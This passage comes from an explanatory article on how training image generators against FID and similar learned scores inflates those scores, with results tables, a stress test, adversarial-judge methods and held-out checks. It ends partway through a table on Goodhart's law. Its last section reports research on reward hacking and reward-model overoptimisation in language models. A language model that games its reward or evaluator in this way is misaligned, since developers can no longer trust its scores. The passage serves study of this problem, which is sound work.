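| iMF-B | 3.45 | 0.79 | 15.29 | 11.34 | 5.56 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 8.39 | 6.01 | 2.45 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 | 5.53 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 | 3.24 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |

The Inception-trained generators all end with an FID between 0.72 and 0.79, but their FDr6 values range from 4.86 to 22.48. This training improved JiT-B's FID by 80%, bringing it close to that of pMF-H, a model seven times its size, but made its FDr6 44% worse.

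The larger JiT-H's Fréchet distance fell when measured with Inception, ConvNeXt and, slightly, CLIP, but it rose by 26% with DINOv2 and 74% with SigLIP, and more than doubled with MAE. Yang and colleagues say that generators converted with Inception alone may show artifacts.

The change in the number of steps complicates the comparison. Generating an image in one pass instead of 200 is a real achievement, and the one-step images are far better than they were before training, when JiT-L had a one-step FDr6 of 214.75. But the FIDs also imply that the new images are better than those JiT used to make in 50 steps, and that claim is inflated.

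The JiT versions trained on three networks also work in one step, and all of them have a much better FDr6 than the 50-step originals, so one-step generation alone doesn't explain the worse FDr6. For JiT-H, the distance fell by 66% when measured with ConvNeXt, 51% with DINOv2 and 49% with CLIP, none of which was used in training. Inception's features alone evidently don't contain enough information to train a generator almost from scratch to make good images, whereas pMF and iMF could already make good images and only needed to improve.

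Training JiT-L on SigLIP alone improved its FDr6 from 10.73 to 9.04 but more than tripled its distance with MAE. Adding MAE to the training brought the FDr6 down to 3.83.

More training on Inception can increase the mismatch. *AdvFD* (2026) reports that between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, JiT-B's distance fell by another 29.4% when measured with Inception but rose by 8.5% when measured with CLIP.

Yang and colleagues also retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to generate an image in one pass instead of 56. They trained one version with three million web photographs as the reference set and another with 60,000 stylized pictures made by GPT-4o. The first tended to produce realistic images and the second stylized ones. A low Fréchet distance therefore means only that the images resemble the reference set, which may not be realistic. This test relied on sample images rather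 than measurements.

### A deliberate stress test

Yang and colleagues found that a queue makes it possible to train on IS. They then trained pMF-B with a learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, 100 times the usual one to see how much the Inception-based scores could improve.

| pMF-B | IS | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 254.6 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| After the stress test | 660 | 2.09 | 50.66 |

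Both standard scores improved, but the generator's images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. An IS of 660 is almost three times that of real validation photographs. In other early experiments, the team repeatedly got poor images with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and IS values between 500 and 900, which led them to develop FDr6.

The test proves that a generator can produce visibly bad images and still have excellent FID and IS values, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on FID has this result. Such a high learning rate can damage a generator whatever the loss, and training on IS rewards confident labels in a way that training on FID does not. With the usual learning rate and no IS in the loss, pMF-B improved in every feature space.

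The damage also looked different from Barratt and Sharma's adversarial changes to noise, which were too small to see. Barratt and Sharma adjusted each image's pixels separately, whereas a generator has to make its changes through weights shared by all its images. This may be why the generator's changes appeared as visible patterns.

### What the human study tested

FDr6 is also computed by networks, so Yang and colleagues ran a human study to check that they had not just gamed a broader measure. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes. For each vote, a participant compared two nine-image grids from the same ImageNet category and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or called it a tie. The researchers hid the models' names, put the grids in random order and counted a tie as half a vote for each side.

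In one part of the study, voters compared image grids from trained generators and their originals in the pMF, iMF and JiT families. Both grids started from the same noise, so they showed roughly the same pictures. Voters preferred the trained version in all three families. In the other part, real photographs beat every generator, and the trained pMF-H came closest to them.

These results confirm that optimizing a Fréchet distance can produce visibly better images, even when it also cuts the number of steps. But every generator trained this way in the study was trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together. None was trained on Inception alone, so the study cannot show whether people would prefer the pMF-B with an FID of 0.81 to the original, or notice that the Inception-trained JiT-B is worse than the 50-step version. For those generators, the evidence comes from the other feature spaces and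 the researchers' own inspection.

The panel was also small. Each person cast about 170 votes on average, so one voter's taste could affect the totals more than in the study by Stein and colleagues, which had more than a thousand participants.

### Extension to autoregressive generators

An autoregressive generator builds an image from tokens, which are entries in a fixed codebook of visual elements. It predicts each token from the previous ones, and a decoder then turns the full sequence into pixels. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) adapted FD-loss to such generators, which required solving two problems that do not arise with pMF or JiT.

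First, choosing a token is all or nothing, so a small change in the weights usually changes no token and gives no gradient. The researchers used a standard trick called a straight-through estimator. If $p$ is the generator's list of probabilities for a token and $h$ is a list with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others, the decoder receives

$$p+\mathrm{sg}(h-p)$$

This expression equals $h$ exactly, so the decoder produces a normal image. But training treats the part inside sg as a constant, so the gradient passes through $p$ as if the decoder had received the probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that this gradient is biased.

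Second, these generators normally learn to predict each token from the correct tokens of a real image, but when they generate an image they have to continue from tokens they produced themselves. So each training step first generates a complete image without tracking gradients, then runs the generator again over the same tokens to recompute their probabilities. Using real images' tokens in the second pass instead raised FID from 3.32 to 43.07 for one generator, VAR-d16.

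In the main experiment, they trained eight generators on Inception, MAE and SigLIP. On average, FID fell by 41.4% and FDr6 by 52.0%, with no change in the number of prediction rounds. As a fairer check, they measured the distances with ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which had no part in the training, and all three fell for all eight generators. These are the changes for four of them:

| Generator | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | CLIP |
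|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-B | 5.30 to 2.58 (−51%) | −33% | −29% | −17% |
| TiTok-B-64 | 2.42 to 1.43 (−41%) | −39% | −32% | −28% |
| VAR-d16 | 3.32 to 1.88 (−43%) | −20% | −58% | −56% |
| VAR-d24 | 2.15 to 1.51 (−30%) | −42% | −65% | −66% |

VAR-d24 improved more in every held-out feature space than in FID, the opposite of what we would expect if its FID gain were inflated. LlamaGen-B's gain also looks real, but FID probably overstates it. The study did not use human raters.

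A shorter experiment on LlamaGen-B compared different sets of networks after 3,000 steps:

| Networks used in training | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 5.30 | 16.76 |
| Inception | 3.06 | 16.97 |
| Inception and MAE | 3.20 | 14.15 |
| Inception, MAE and SigLIP | 4.09 | 12.30 |

With Inception alone, FID fell by 42% while FDr6 stayed almost the same. FDr6 includes Inception's improvement, and the average ratio for the other five networks rose by about 3%. LlamaGen-B used 256 prediction rounds both before and after, so this is a cleaner example of inflation than JiT. However, it is only one short run, and the 3% rise may be due to chance.

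Zhang and colleagues still chose the Fréchet distance over a version of maximum mean discrepancy because it gave a lower FID. They tried both in the same three feature spaces. On VAR-d16, maximum mean discrepancy gave a better FDr6 (5.71 compared with 6.08) and took less time per step, but its FID was 5.63, compared with 3.14 for the Fréchet distance.

### FID as a reward

Reinforcement learning, which tries out variations and makes the successful ones more likely, can also train a generator on FID without a gradient from Inception. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept a set of 5,000 generated images, replaced 50 of them with new ones and recomputed the set's FID. The lower the FID, the larger the reward for the process that had made the 50 new images.

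Over 450 training steps, the FID of the diffusion model SiT-XL/2, run without guidance, fell 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77. The distance measured with DINOv2, which was not part of the reward, fell 28%. When pMF-B was trained on Inception through FD-loss, the two distances fell 76% and 26%. That SiT's distances fell by similar percentages suggests that almost all of its FID gain was real, perhaps because the training was brief and SiT had more room to improve. The reward also gives no information about individual pixels, which may make Inception's weaknesses harder to exploit.

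## Fréchet hacking and judges that keep learning

Training on FID can improve a generator's images for a while and then lower only the score. *AdvFD*, published in August 2026, uses the term Fréchet hacking for the stage of training in which the distance used as the training target keeps improving while image quality, or the distance in other feature spaces, stalls or gets worse. A generator whose last 20,000 steps were all hacking can still end up better than it started in every feature space.

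The paper's explanation focuses on frozen judges, scoring networks whose weights stay fixed while a generator trains against them. A frozen judge fails to detect the same flaws at every step, so the training does not remove them. Developers can respond by adding more frozen judges or by letting a judge keep learning.

### Two demonstrations

In the first experiment, the researchers kept the weights of the one-step generator pMF-B fixed and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, although it left visible, fine-grained artifacts all over the images. Clean images from pMF-L, a generator 3.5 times the size, have an FID of 2.72, so the noisy images rank higher by FID.

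Adding the same fixed pattern to every image can lower FID if it moves most images' features in a similar direction, toward the average for real photographs, which shrinks the first term of the formula. The pattern can't repair a badly drawn object, because it is the same for every image. Earlier attacks, such as Barratt and Sharma's on the Inception Score, calculated a separate change for each image. A single pattern is more worrying for training, because a generator could probably learn to add it to everything.

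In the second experiment, the JiT-B run, further training on Inception's features lowered the Inception distance by 29.4% but raised the CLIP distance by 8.5%. Yang and colleagues also compared JiT-B before and after such training, but in their comparison the number of sampling steps changed too. Here the generator uses one step both before and after the further training, so the number of steps cannot explain why the two distances moved in opposite directions. However, this is a single run, and CLIP is the only held-out network in the comparison.

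A developer could limit the damage by watching a held-out distance and stopping training when it starts to rise. But the network used to compute that distance would then no longer be held out, so the final check would need a different network.

### Adding more frozen judges

FD-loss already has a version with three frozen judges (Inception, SigLIP and MAE), which leaves ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP as held-out networks. For JiT-B, the average ratio to real validation photographs is 5.53 over all six networks and 8.45 over the held-out three. The published averages also give the figure for the three training networks, and with it a comparison of the gains:

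| Generator | Training networks, before | After | Held-out networks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 16.2 | 2.6 (−84%) | 15.06 | 8.45 (−44%) |
| JiT-H | 6.3 | 0.9 (−86%) | 9.07 | 4.44 (−51%) |
| pMF-H | 7.7 | 1.1 (−86%) | 6.09 | 2.69 (−56%) |

The held-out distances fell by about half, so a large part of the gain is real, but the training distances fell much more. Averaged over its training networks, JiT-H's output is now closer to the training set than real validation photographs are, but it is more than four times as far away as those photographs when averaged over the held-out networks. Most of that held-out average comes from CLIP, where JiT-H's ratio is 10.37, compared with 2.10 for DINOv2 and 0.86 for ConvNeXt.

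Feng and colleagues tested whether a stronger network than Inception or MAE would force the images to be realistic. They trained pMF-H on DINOv2's features alone for 1,000 steps and measured the result with a ratio like those in FDr6, but based on sorted projections, the approach behind MIND. The ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.01, practically the same as for real photographs. Some pictures became very convincing, including a lizard that is hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys.

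Their remedy was to train on ten frozen networks at once and keep changing the weight given to each. The weight depends on how far the generated images still are from the level of real photographs in that network's feature space. A network drops out once the images reach that level, and the rest share a fixed total weight, with most of it going to those with the largest remaining gaps. In a test of 100 steps, this lowered the worst ratio from 4.83 to 3.49, while equal weights lowered it to 4.06. The averages were almost the same, at 1.88 and 1.90.

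The full training started from a pMF-H that Yang and colleagues had already trained on three networks. Over 14 networks, the average ratio fell from 2.05 to 1.30. The gain was again smaller on the four networks left out of the training, where the average fell from 1.98 to 1.54, and one of them, the image encoder of the FLUX generator, showed no gain (1.35 before and 1.36 after). With ten judges, however, the remaining distance is also much smaller.

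The changing weights also undid some earlier hacking. The starting model scored better than real photographs with Inception, ConvNeXt and MAE, at ratios of 0.60 to 0.67. After the new training, these ratios rose to between 0.83 and 1.27. A developer looking only at those three networks would have thought the generator had got worse.

### Training the judge along with the generator

A generator may still develop flaws that none of the frozen judges detects, however many there are. AdvFD therefore keeps the three frozen networks and adds a fourth, $\psi$, which starts as a copy of Inception and learns during training. Training alternates between two steps.

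In the generator step, all four networks stay fixed and the generator's weights $\theta$ change to reduce

$$D_{\text{frozen}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_\psi(\theta)$$

The first term is the sum of the three frozen distances, as in FD-loss. The second is the Fréchet distance in the feature space of $\psi$, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 for JiT and 0.05 for pMF.

The judge step keeps the generator fixed and changes the weights of $\psi$ to *increase* $D_\psi$, so that the features of $\psi$ separate real and generated images more clearly. There is one judge step for every two generator steps. The researchers start using the fourth network after 1,000 steps, phase it in over the next 4,000, and limit how much its weights can change in each judge step.

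Suppose a generator's average is off by 0.1 on a feature that responds to heads and by 2 on one that responds to texture, and the frozen judges measure only the heads. The loss is then $0.1^2=0.01$, and the texture never improves. A trainable judge can raise its distance by responding to texture instead, which adds as much as $2^2=4$ to the loss and strongly pushes the generator to correct the texture. Once the texture is corrected, the judge can raise its distance more by responding to something else. The frozen judges are still useful because they keep penalizing bad heads while the trainable judge responds to texture.

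### Enlarged features and whitening

A trainable judge has a much easier way to raise the distance, which is to make all its features larger. Multiplying every feature by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$:

$$\mathrm{FD}_{c\psi}=c^2\,\mathrm{FD}_\psi$$

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in generated ones. The Fréchet distance is then $1+1=2$. If the judge multiplies the feature by 10, the means become 0 and 10, the standard deviations become 10 and 20, and the distance rises to $100+100=200$. The generator's loss is now a hundred times as large, even though the rescaled feature separates real from generated images no better than before.

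AdvFD prevents this by whitening, which rescales the features so that those of real images always have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with each other:

$$\bar\psi(x)=\big(\psi(x)-\mu_r\big)\,(\Sigma_r+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features under the current judge, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\epsilon=0.001$ prevents division by values near zero. In the example, the enlarged feature has a standard deviation of 10 in real images, so whitening divides it by 10 and the distance returns to 2. The researchers prove that exact whitening also cancels any other invertible linear remixing of the features. The judge can then raise the distance only by changing which image properties its features reflect.

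In practice, the cancellation is approximate because the real images' statistics are running averages that lag slightly behind the judge, so the judge's features still grow somewhat during training. Without whitening, the features grew by several orders of magnitude and the generated images degraded severely. JiT-B's held-out ratio rose to 40.54, far worse than the original 50-step model's 15.06.

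### Results with an adapting judge

AdvFD lowered the held-out average for all six generators tested. The table compares it with FD-loss on the same three frozen networks, again with the average for the training networks calculated from the published figures:

| Generator | Training networks, FD-loss | AdvFD | Held-out networks, FD-loss | AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 2.6 | 1.8 (−31%) | 8.45 | 6.03 (−29%) |
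| JiT-L | 1.0 | 0.8 (−20%) | 5.46 | 3.20 (−41%) |
| JiT-H | 0.9 | 0.7 (−22%) | 4.44 | 2.93 (−34%) |
| pMF-B | 2.5 | 2.4 (−4%) | 4.49 | 4.22 (−6%) |
| pMF-L | 1.5 | 1.2 (−17%) | 2.72 | 2.57 (−6%) |
| pMF-H | 1.1 | 1.0 (−10%) | 2.69 | 2.50 (−7%) |

If AdvFD worked mainly by preventing hacking, the held-out distances should fall more than the training distances. They clearly did for JiT-L and JiT-H. For JiT-B, both averages fell by about the same proportion, and for the two larger pMF models the held-out average fell less. In those cases AdvFD looks more like a generally better training signal than a fix for hacking in particular. The JiT models may have gained more because they had to learn one-step generation during this training, while the pMF models already could do it, though the training settings also differed.

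AdvFD adds a network and extra computing time as well as adaptation, so the researchers ran controls on JiT-B to separate their effects. They also tried two other additions that learn during training, PatchGAN and DMD. PatchGAN is a discriminator that classifies small patches of an image as real or fake. DMD compares a pretrained diffusion model with a second one that keeps training on the generator's output, and uses the difference between them to correct the images.

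| Training of JiT-B | FID | Training networks | Held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, run for as long as AdvFD takes | 1.71 | 6.8 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss with an extra Inception network, frozen | 1.62 | 13.3 | 8.71 |
| The same extra network, trainable (AdvFD) | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.03 |
| FD-loss with PatchGAN | 0.90 | 2.2 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss with DMD | 1.77 | 5.1 | 6.75 |

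The most informative comparison is between the frozen and trainable versions of the extra network. Both runs started with the same judges and took the same time, but the frozen version was worse than plain FD-loss on every measure, while the trainable version was better on every measure. The benefit therefore depends on letting the network learn. This also answers the objection that AdvFD builds its new judge from Inception, the network that is easiest to exploit. According to the paper, Inception is a weak training target because it is fixed, and a judge that changes will not keep missing the same flaws.

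But the frozen version's failure does not fit the definition of Fréchet hacking. Its held-out average is only 3% worse than with FD-loss, while its average for the training networks is five times as high. Longer training with FD-loss shows the same pattern. These runs failed to reach their targets, which suggests unstable or conflicting training signals rather than a model exploiting a judge's weaknesses. One possible reason in the frozen case is whitening, which gives Inception's minor features as much influence as its major ones.

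PatchGAN comes closer to the definition. It improved FID and the training networks' average but made the held-out average worse, even though its discriminator adapts throughout training. DMD achieved about 70% of AdvFD's held-out improvement, but with a worse FID. So adaptation alone doesn't guarantee a better result, and AdvFD is not the only adaptive method that helps.

The judge's initial weights also affect the result. Starting from random weights instead of Inception's gave a held-out average of 7.63. The researchers suggest that an untrained network can more easily separate real from generated images by superficial details. Copies of SigLIP and MAE gave 7.40 and 7.42, but because of memory limits the researchers trained only small add-on matrices in those networks, so the comparison favours Inception.

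The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. Doubling it to 0.2 raised the average over all six networks from 3.92 to 5.46, close to FD-loss's 5.53. The final method uses the weight and starting network that gave the best held-out average for JiT-B. If the researchers chose them for that reason, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP were not strictly held out. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because every other weight and starting network they tried also beat FD-loss's held-out average of 8.45.

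### Comparison with a GAN's discriminator

The alternating steps closely resemble GAN training, in which the discriminator also changes with the generator. This may partly explain why artifacts appeared when Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed a GAN's discriminator and continued training on FID alone.

A discriminator gives each image a single number and is trained to push the numbers for real and generated images apart. AdvFD's judge instead gives each image a list of features, and a fixed formula compares the means and covariances of the real and generated sets. This comparison penalizes missing variety directly, which a discriminator that rates images one at a time may not do. AdvFD also retrains the feature network. The discriminators in Projected GAN learn too, but they use features from a frozen classifier and cannot detect anything those features leave out.

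Because the judge keeps adapting, its distance no longer works as a measurement. If the distance is 5 after 20,000 steps and still 5 after 60,000, we can't tell from that alone whether the generator made no progress or improved a great deal while the judge learned to detect subtler flaws. A falling distance is ambiguous too.

Comparisons between papers are even less meaningful, because each training run ends with a different judge, adapted to the flaws of one generator. Two generators with the same adaptive distance could differ greatly in quality. Researchers could freeze one of these judges and share it as a standard, but later generators could then exploit it. The evaluation of AdvFD therefore relies on the six frozen networks of FDr6. An adapting judge can improve a generator, but ranking generators still requires a fixed network or human raters.

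### Better results with frozen features

Two other methods from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that frozen judges are the main problem. Both use the same three frozen networks as FD-loss and reach held-out averages similar to or better than AdvFD's.

*Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AMFD, a method in which only part of the judge keeps learning. The feature networks that define the comparison stay frozen, but small additional networks learn to estimate the statistics of the real and generated features. Their training alternates with the generator's, so the estimates adapt as the generator changes. Liu and colleagues report that this makes training more robust than calculating the statistics exactly.

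Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that adapted FD-loss to autoregressive generators, changed the comparison instead in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*. Their method, MGFlow, describes the real features as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own mean and covariance. It assigns the generated images to these clusters in the same proportions as the real ones, then matches each cluster separately.

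A feature that is always −1 or 1 in real images, equally often, but follows a standard bell curve in generated ones has a Fréchet distance of zero. With one cluster at −1 and another at 1, the lower half of the generated values goes to the first cluster. That half has a mean of about −0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.60, so its distance from the cluster is

$$(-1+0.80)^2+(0-0.60)^2\approx 0.40$$

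The upper half gives the same result, and the generator now gets a training signal to change. One version of MGFlow adds up Fréchet distances this way, but the more successful version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matched clusters.

The next table shows held-out averages for three generators, each trained on the same three networks. AMFD's figures are for the version that estimates statistics over all categories together, and MGFlow's are for the Kullback–Leibler version.

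| Training | JiT-B | JiT-H | pMF-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.06 | 9.07 | 6.09 |
| FD-loss | 8.45 | 4.44 | 2.69 |
| AdvFD | 6.03 | 2.93 | 2.50 |
| AMFD | 6.13 | 2.78 | 2.30 |
| MGFlow | 5.70 | 2.57 | 1.88 |

MGFlow has the lowest average in every column without using a judge that learns. Part of what *AdvFD* attributes to frozen networks may therefore come from a formula that keeps only one mean and one covariance for all the images. In a controlled test on pMF-B, Zhang and colleagues trained on Inception's features alone for 10 epochs and varied only the number of clusters. The average over the five other networks was 15.04 with one cluster and 13.41 with 16, which is 11% lower. A finer comparison helps, but most of the distance remains, so the choice of networks still matters more.

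The larger gains can't be attributed to the clusters alone either. The MGFlow version that sums Fréchet distances reached only 4.42 on JiT-H, about the same as FD-loss. The better version used more clusters, a different divergence and different weights for the networks. The comparison also relies on each team's published figures for its own method. The small gap between AdvFD and AMFD could come from chance or training details.

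Someone choosing between these methods by FID would instead pick AdvFD, which has the lower scores, at 0.79 for JiT-B and 0.72 for JiT-H, compared with 1.28 and 0.94 for MGFlow. All four scores are already well below the FID of real photographs.

### The remaining distance from real photographs

The generators trained with AdvFD have held-out averages between 2.50 and 6.03, so even the best is 2.5 times as far from the training set as real validation photographs are. The researchers tested only on ImageNet pictures at 256 pixels and left higher resolutions, text-to-image generation and video to future work.

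*AdvFD* also reports no human study. Its evidence that the images look better is sample pictures and held-out distances. In the samples, AdvFD's images have cleaner textures and more coherent objects than FD-loss's. A visible improvement is plausible for JiT-L, whose average held-out distance fell by 41%. For pMF-H the average fell by only 7%, and only a careful comparison by human raters could show whether people can see the difference.

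## Does the lesson extend to other learned judges?

Developers also use trained networks to grade how helpful a chatbot's answer is, or how much people will like a picture. If the weaknesses of FID and the Inception Score (IS) come from learned scoring in general, those networks should have them too. The general argument has four steps:

1. A trained network discards information about an image.
2. Some changes to an image therefore improve its score without making it more realistic.
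3. Optimization finds such changes, and finds more of them as it gets stronger.
4. A score that someone has optimized is therefore weaker evidence of realism than one that nobody has optimized.

### Discarded information

Inception turns 268,203 pixel values into 2,048 features, so the pixels of any image can be changed by a tiny amount in at least 266,155 independent directions with almost no effect on the features.

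*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to all learned evaluators and calls it the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluator compresses a complicated human goal into a simple score, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. The paper describes reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted, as an "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

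A learned judge that discards information can be gamed only if some of that information affects realism. A good judge has to discard some details, such as whether a dog faces left or right, because they don't change how realistic a picture is. A network that ignored only such details would have no weakness to exploit, so weaknesses are not inevitable.

Discarded information also explains only why a score can stay the same after a change. To raise a score falsely, an unrealistic image must have the same features as a high-scoring one. Alfarra and colleagues turned noise into such images for Inception, but this may be much harder with other networks. For example, when Santurkar and colleagues followed a robust classifier's gradient, they got recognizable objects instead of noise. Each new judge therefore has to be tested separately for false gains.

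### When stronger optimization helps or harms

The most serious objection to the argument is that optimization also produces real improvements. Yang and colleagues trained generators on three Fréchet distances, and people preferred these generators to the original versions, even though the scores exaggerated some of the gains.

If a learned judge's errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves, a constant share of every gain in score reflects better quality, so quality keeps rising however far the score is optimized. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors have a long tail, with huge ones rare but not vanishingly rare, pushing the score higher can become useless or harmful.

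Suppose the quality of a generator's pictures follows a standard bell curve, and a judge scores them all correctly except for one in 1,000. That picture has a quality of −2, but it contains a pattern that earns it the highest score of all. Someone who always keeps the top-scoring picture gets these results:

| Pictures to choose from | Chance that the pool contains a flawed picture | Average quality of the chosen picture |
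|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | −2.0 |

A researcher who tested only pools of 10 and 100 would conclude that more selection gives better pictures.

### Reward models for text

Researchers have measured this rise and fall most carefully in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to raise the predicted score. Measuring the whole curve with human judges would take too many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from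 90% of those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. To measure how far the output had moved from the original model's, they used $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. These formulas fitted the gold score $R$, which starts at zero:

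$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain disappears. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would double both the height of the peak and its distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell.

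Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. More training data raised the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as the smaller one.

The gold model is itself a learned judge with the same basic design as the proxies. If they share blind spots, the proxies will look more reliable than they would with human judges. The researchers also point out that the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

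*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in language models that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

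Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model, they proved that the average gain in true quality satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $K$ is the divergence from the original model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit, but more data can.

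They tested the dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If the score were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ without the square root fitted about equally well. The experiments used no human judges. They also only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they did not test training a language model against the proxy.

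Under the same theory, nobody could over-optimize a judge whose score is exactly the expected quality of an answer, given the comparisons it learned from. The average quality of any answers chosen based on those comparisons would equal their average score, so more optimization might stop helping but would not make the expected result worse than the score implies. Such a judge would give unfamiliar answers an average score instead of extrapolating to a very high one. No practical reward model is this well calibrated, but the result suggests that the harm comes from overrating unfamiliar outputs, not from learned scoring itself.

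### Image generators trained on preference scores

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its Aesthetic Score, a network's estimate of how attractive a picture is. They stopped training with each method at a score of about 6 and compared the results on 12 other measures. The table includes scores from three networks that learned from people's choices between pictures (PickScore, ImageReward and HPS), along with naturalness measured by NIQE and variety measured by LPIPS. Higher is better for all of these except NIQE.

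| Version | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS | NIQE | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 4.131 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 6.967 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 6.050 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 4.272 | 0.653 |

DDPO, an established method, rewards every denoising step for the finished picture's score. It made the generator worse on all five other measures. SGPO, the researchers' own method, modifies DDPO so that the Aesthetic Score counts only during the middle steps, and the last steps stay close to what the original model would have produced. SGPO raised the Aesthetic Score almost as much as DDPO did, and it also improved PickScore, ImageReward and variety. Two generators with nearly the same optimized score can therefore differ greatly in quality, or at least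 in what other networks measure. SGPO only postpones the problem, since its results also got slightly worse when the researchers pushed the Aesthetic Score past about 7.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a text-to-image generator on CLIP alone, which rewards pictures that match their captions:

| Score | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
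|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (training target) | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

In separate tests, CLIP predicted people's choices between pictures 60% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and about 88% for ICT and HP. Yet ICT and HP gave conflicting results on whether this training had improved the pictures. ICT also measures how well a picture matches its caption, so the pictures may have matched their captions better while becoming less attractive. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show which of its scores to trust after optimization.

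Ba and colleagues also developed a method that trains on several scores and sets separate targets for each prompt. Human judges preferred its pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, which is further evidence that optimizing learned scores can produce better pictures. But only 17.1% of its pictures improved on all four scores.

### How much an optimized score is worth

Training can improve a generator's pictures while making their scores less informative. Suppose half of a generator's pictures are realistic, and a detector passes 90% of the realistic ones and 10% of the others. After the generator is trained against the detector, 80% of its pictures are realistic, but the detector passes 95% of those and 60% of the rest.

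| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic pictures | 50% | 80% |
| Realistic pictures among those that pass | 90% | 86% |
| Factor by which a pass raises the odds of realism | 9 | 1.6 |

The training succeeded, but a pass now provides little information. The objection that optimization often improves real quality does not refute this, because a score can become less informative even when the pictures have improved.

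The conclusion also doesn't establish how far to discount an optimized score. DDPO and SGPO reached almost the same Aesthetic Score with very different side effects, so a reader can't work out the discount from the score alone and would need results from other judges, or human ratings of pictures from the same training run.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart among the image scores:

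| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
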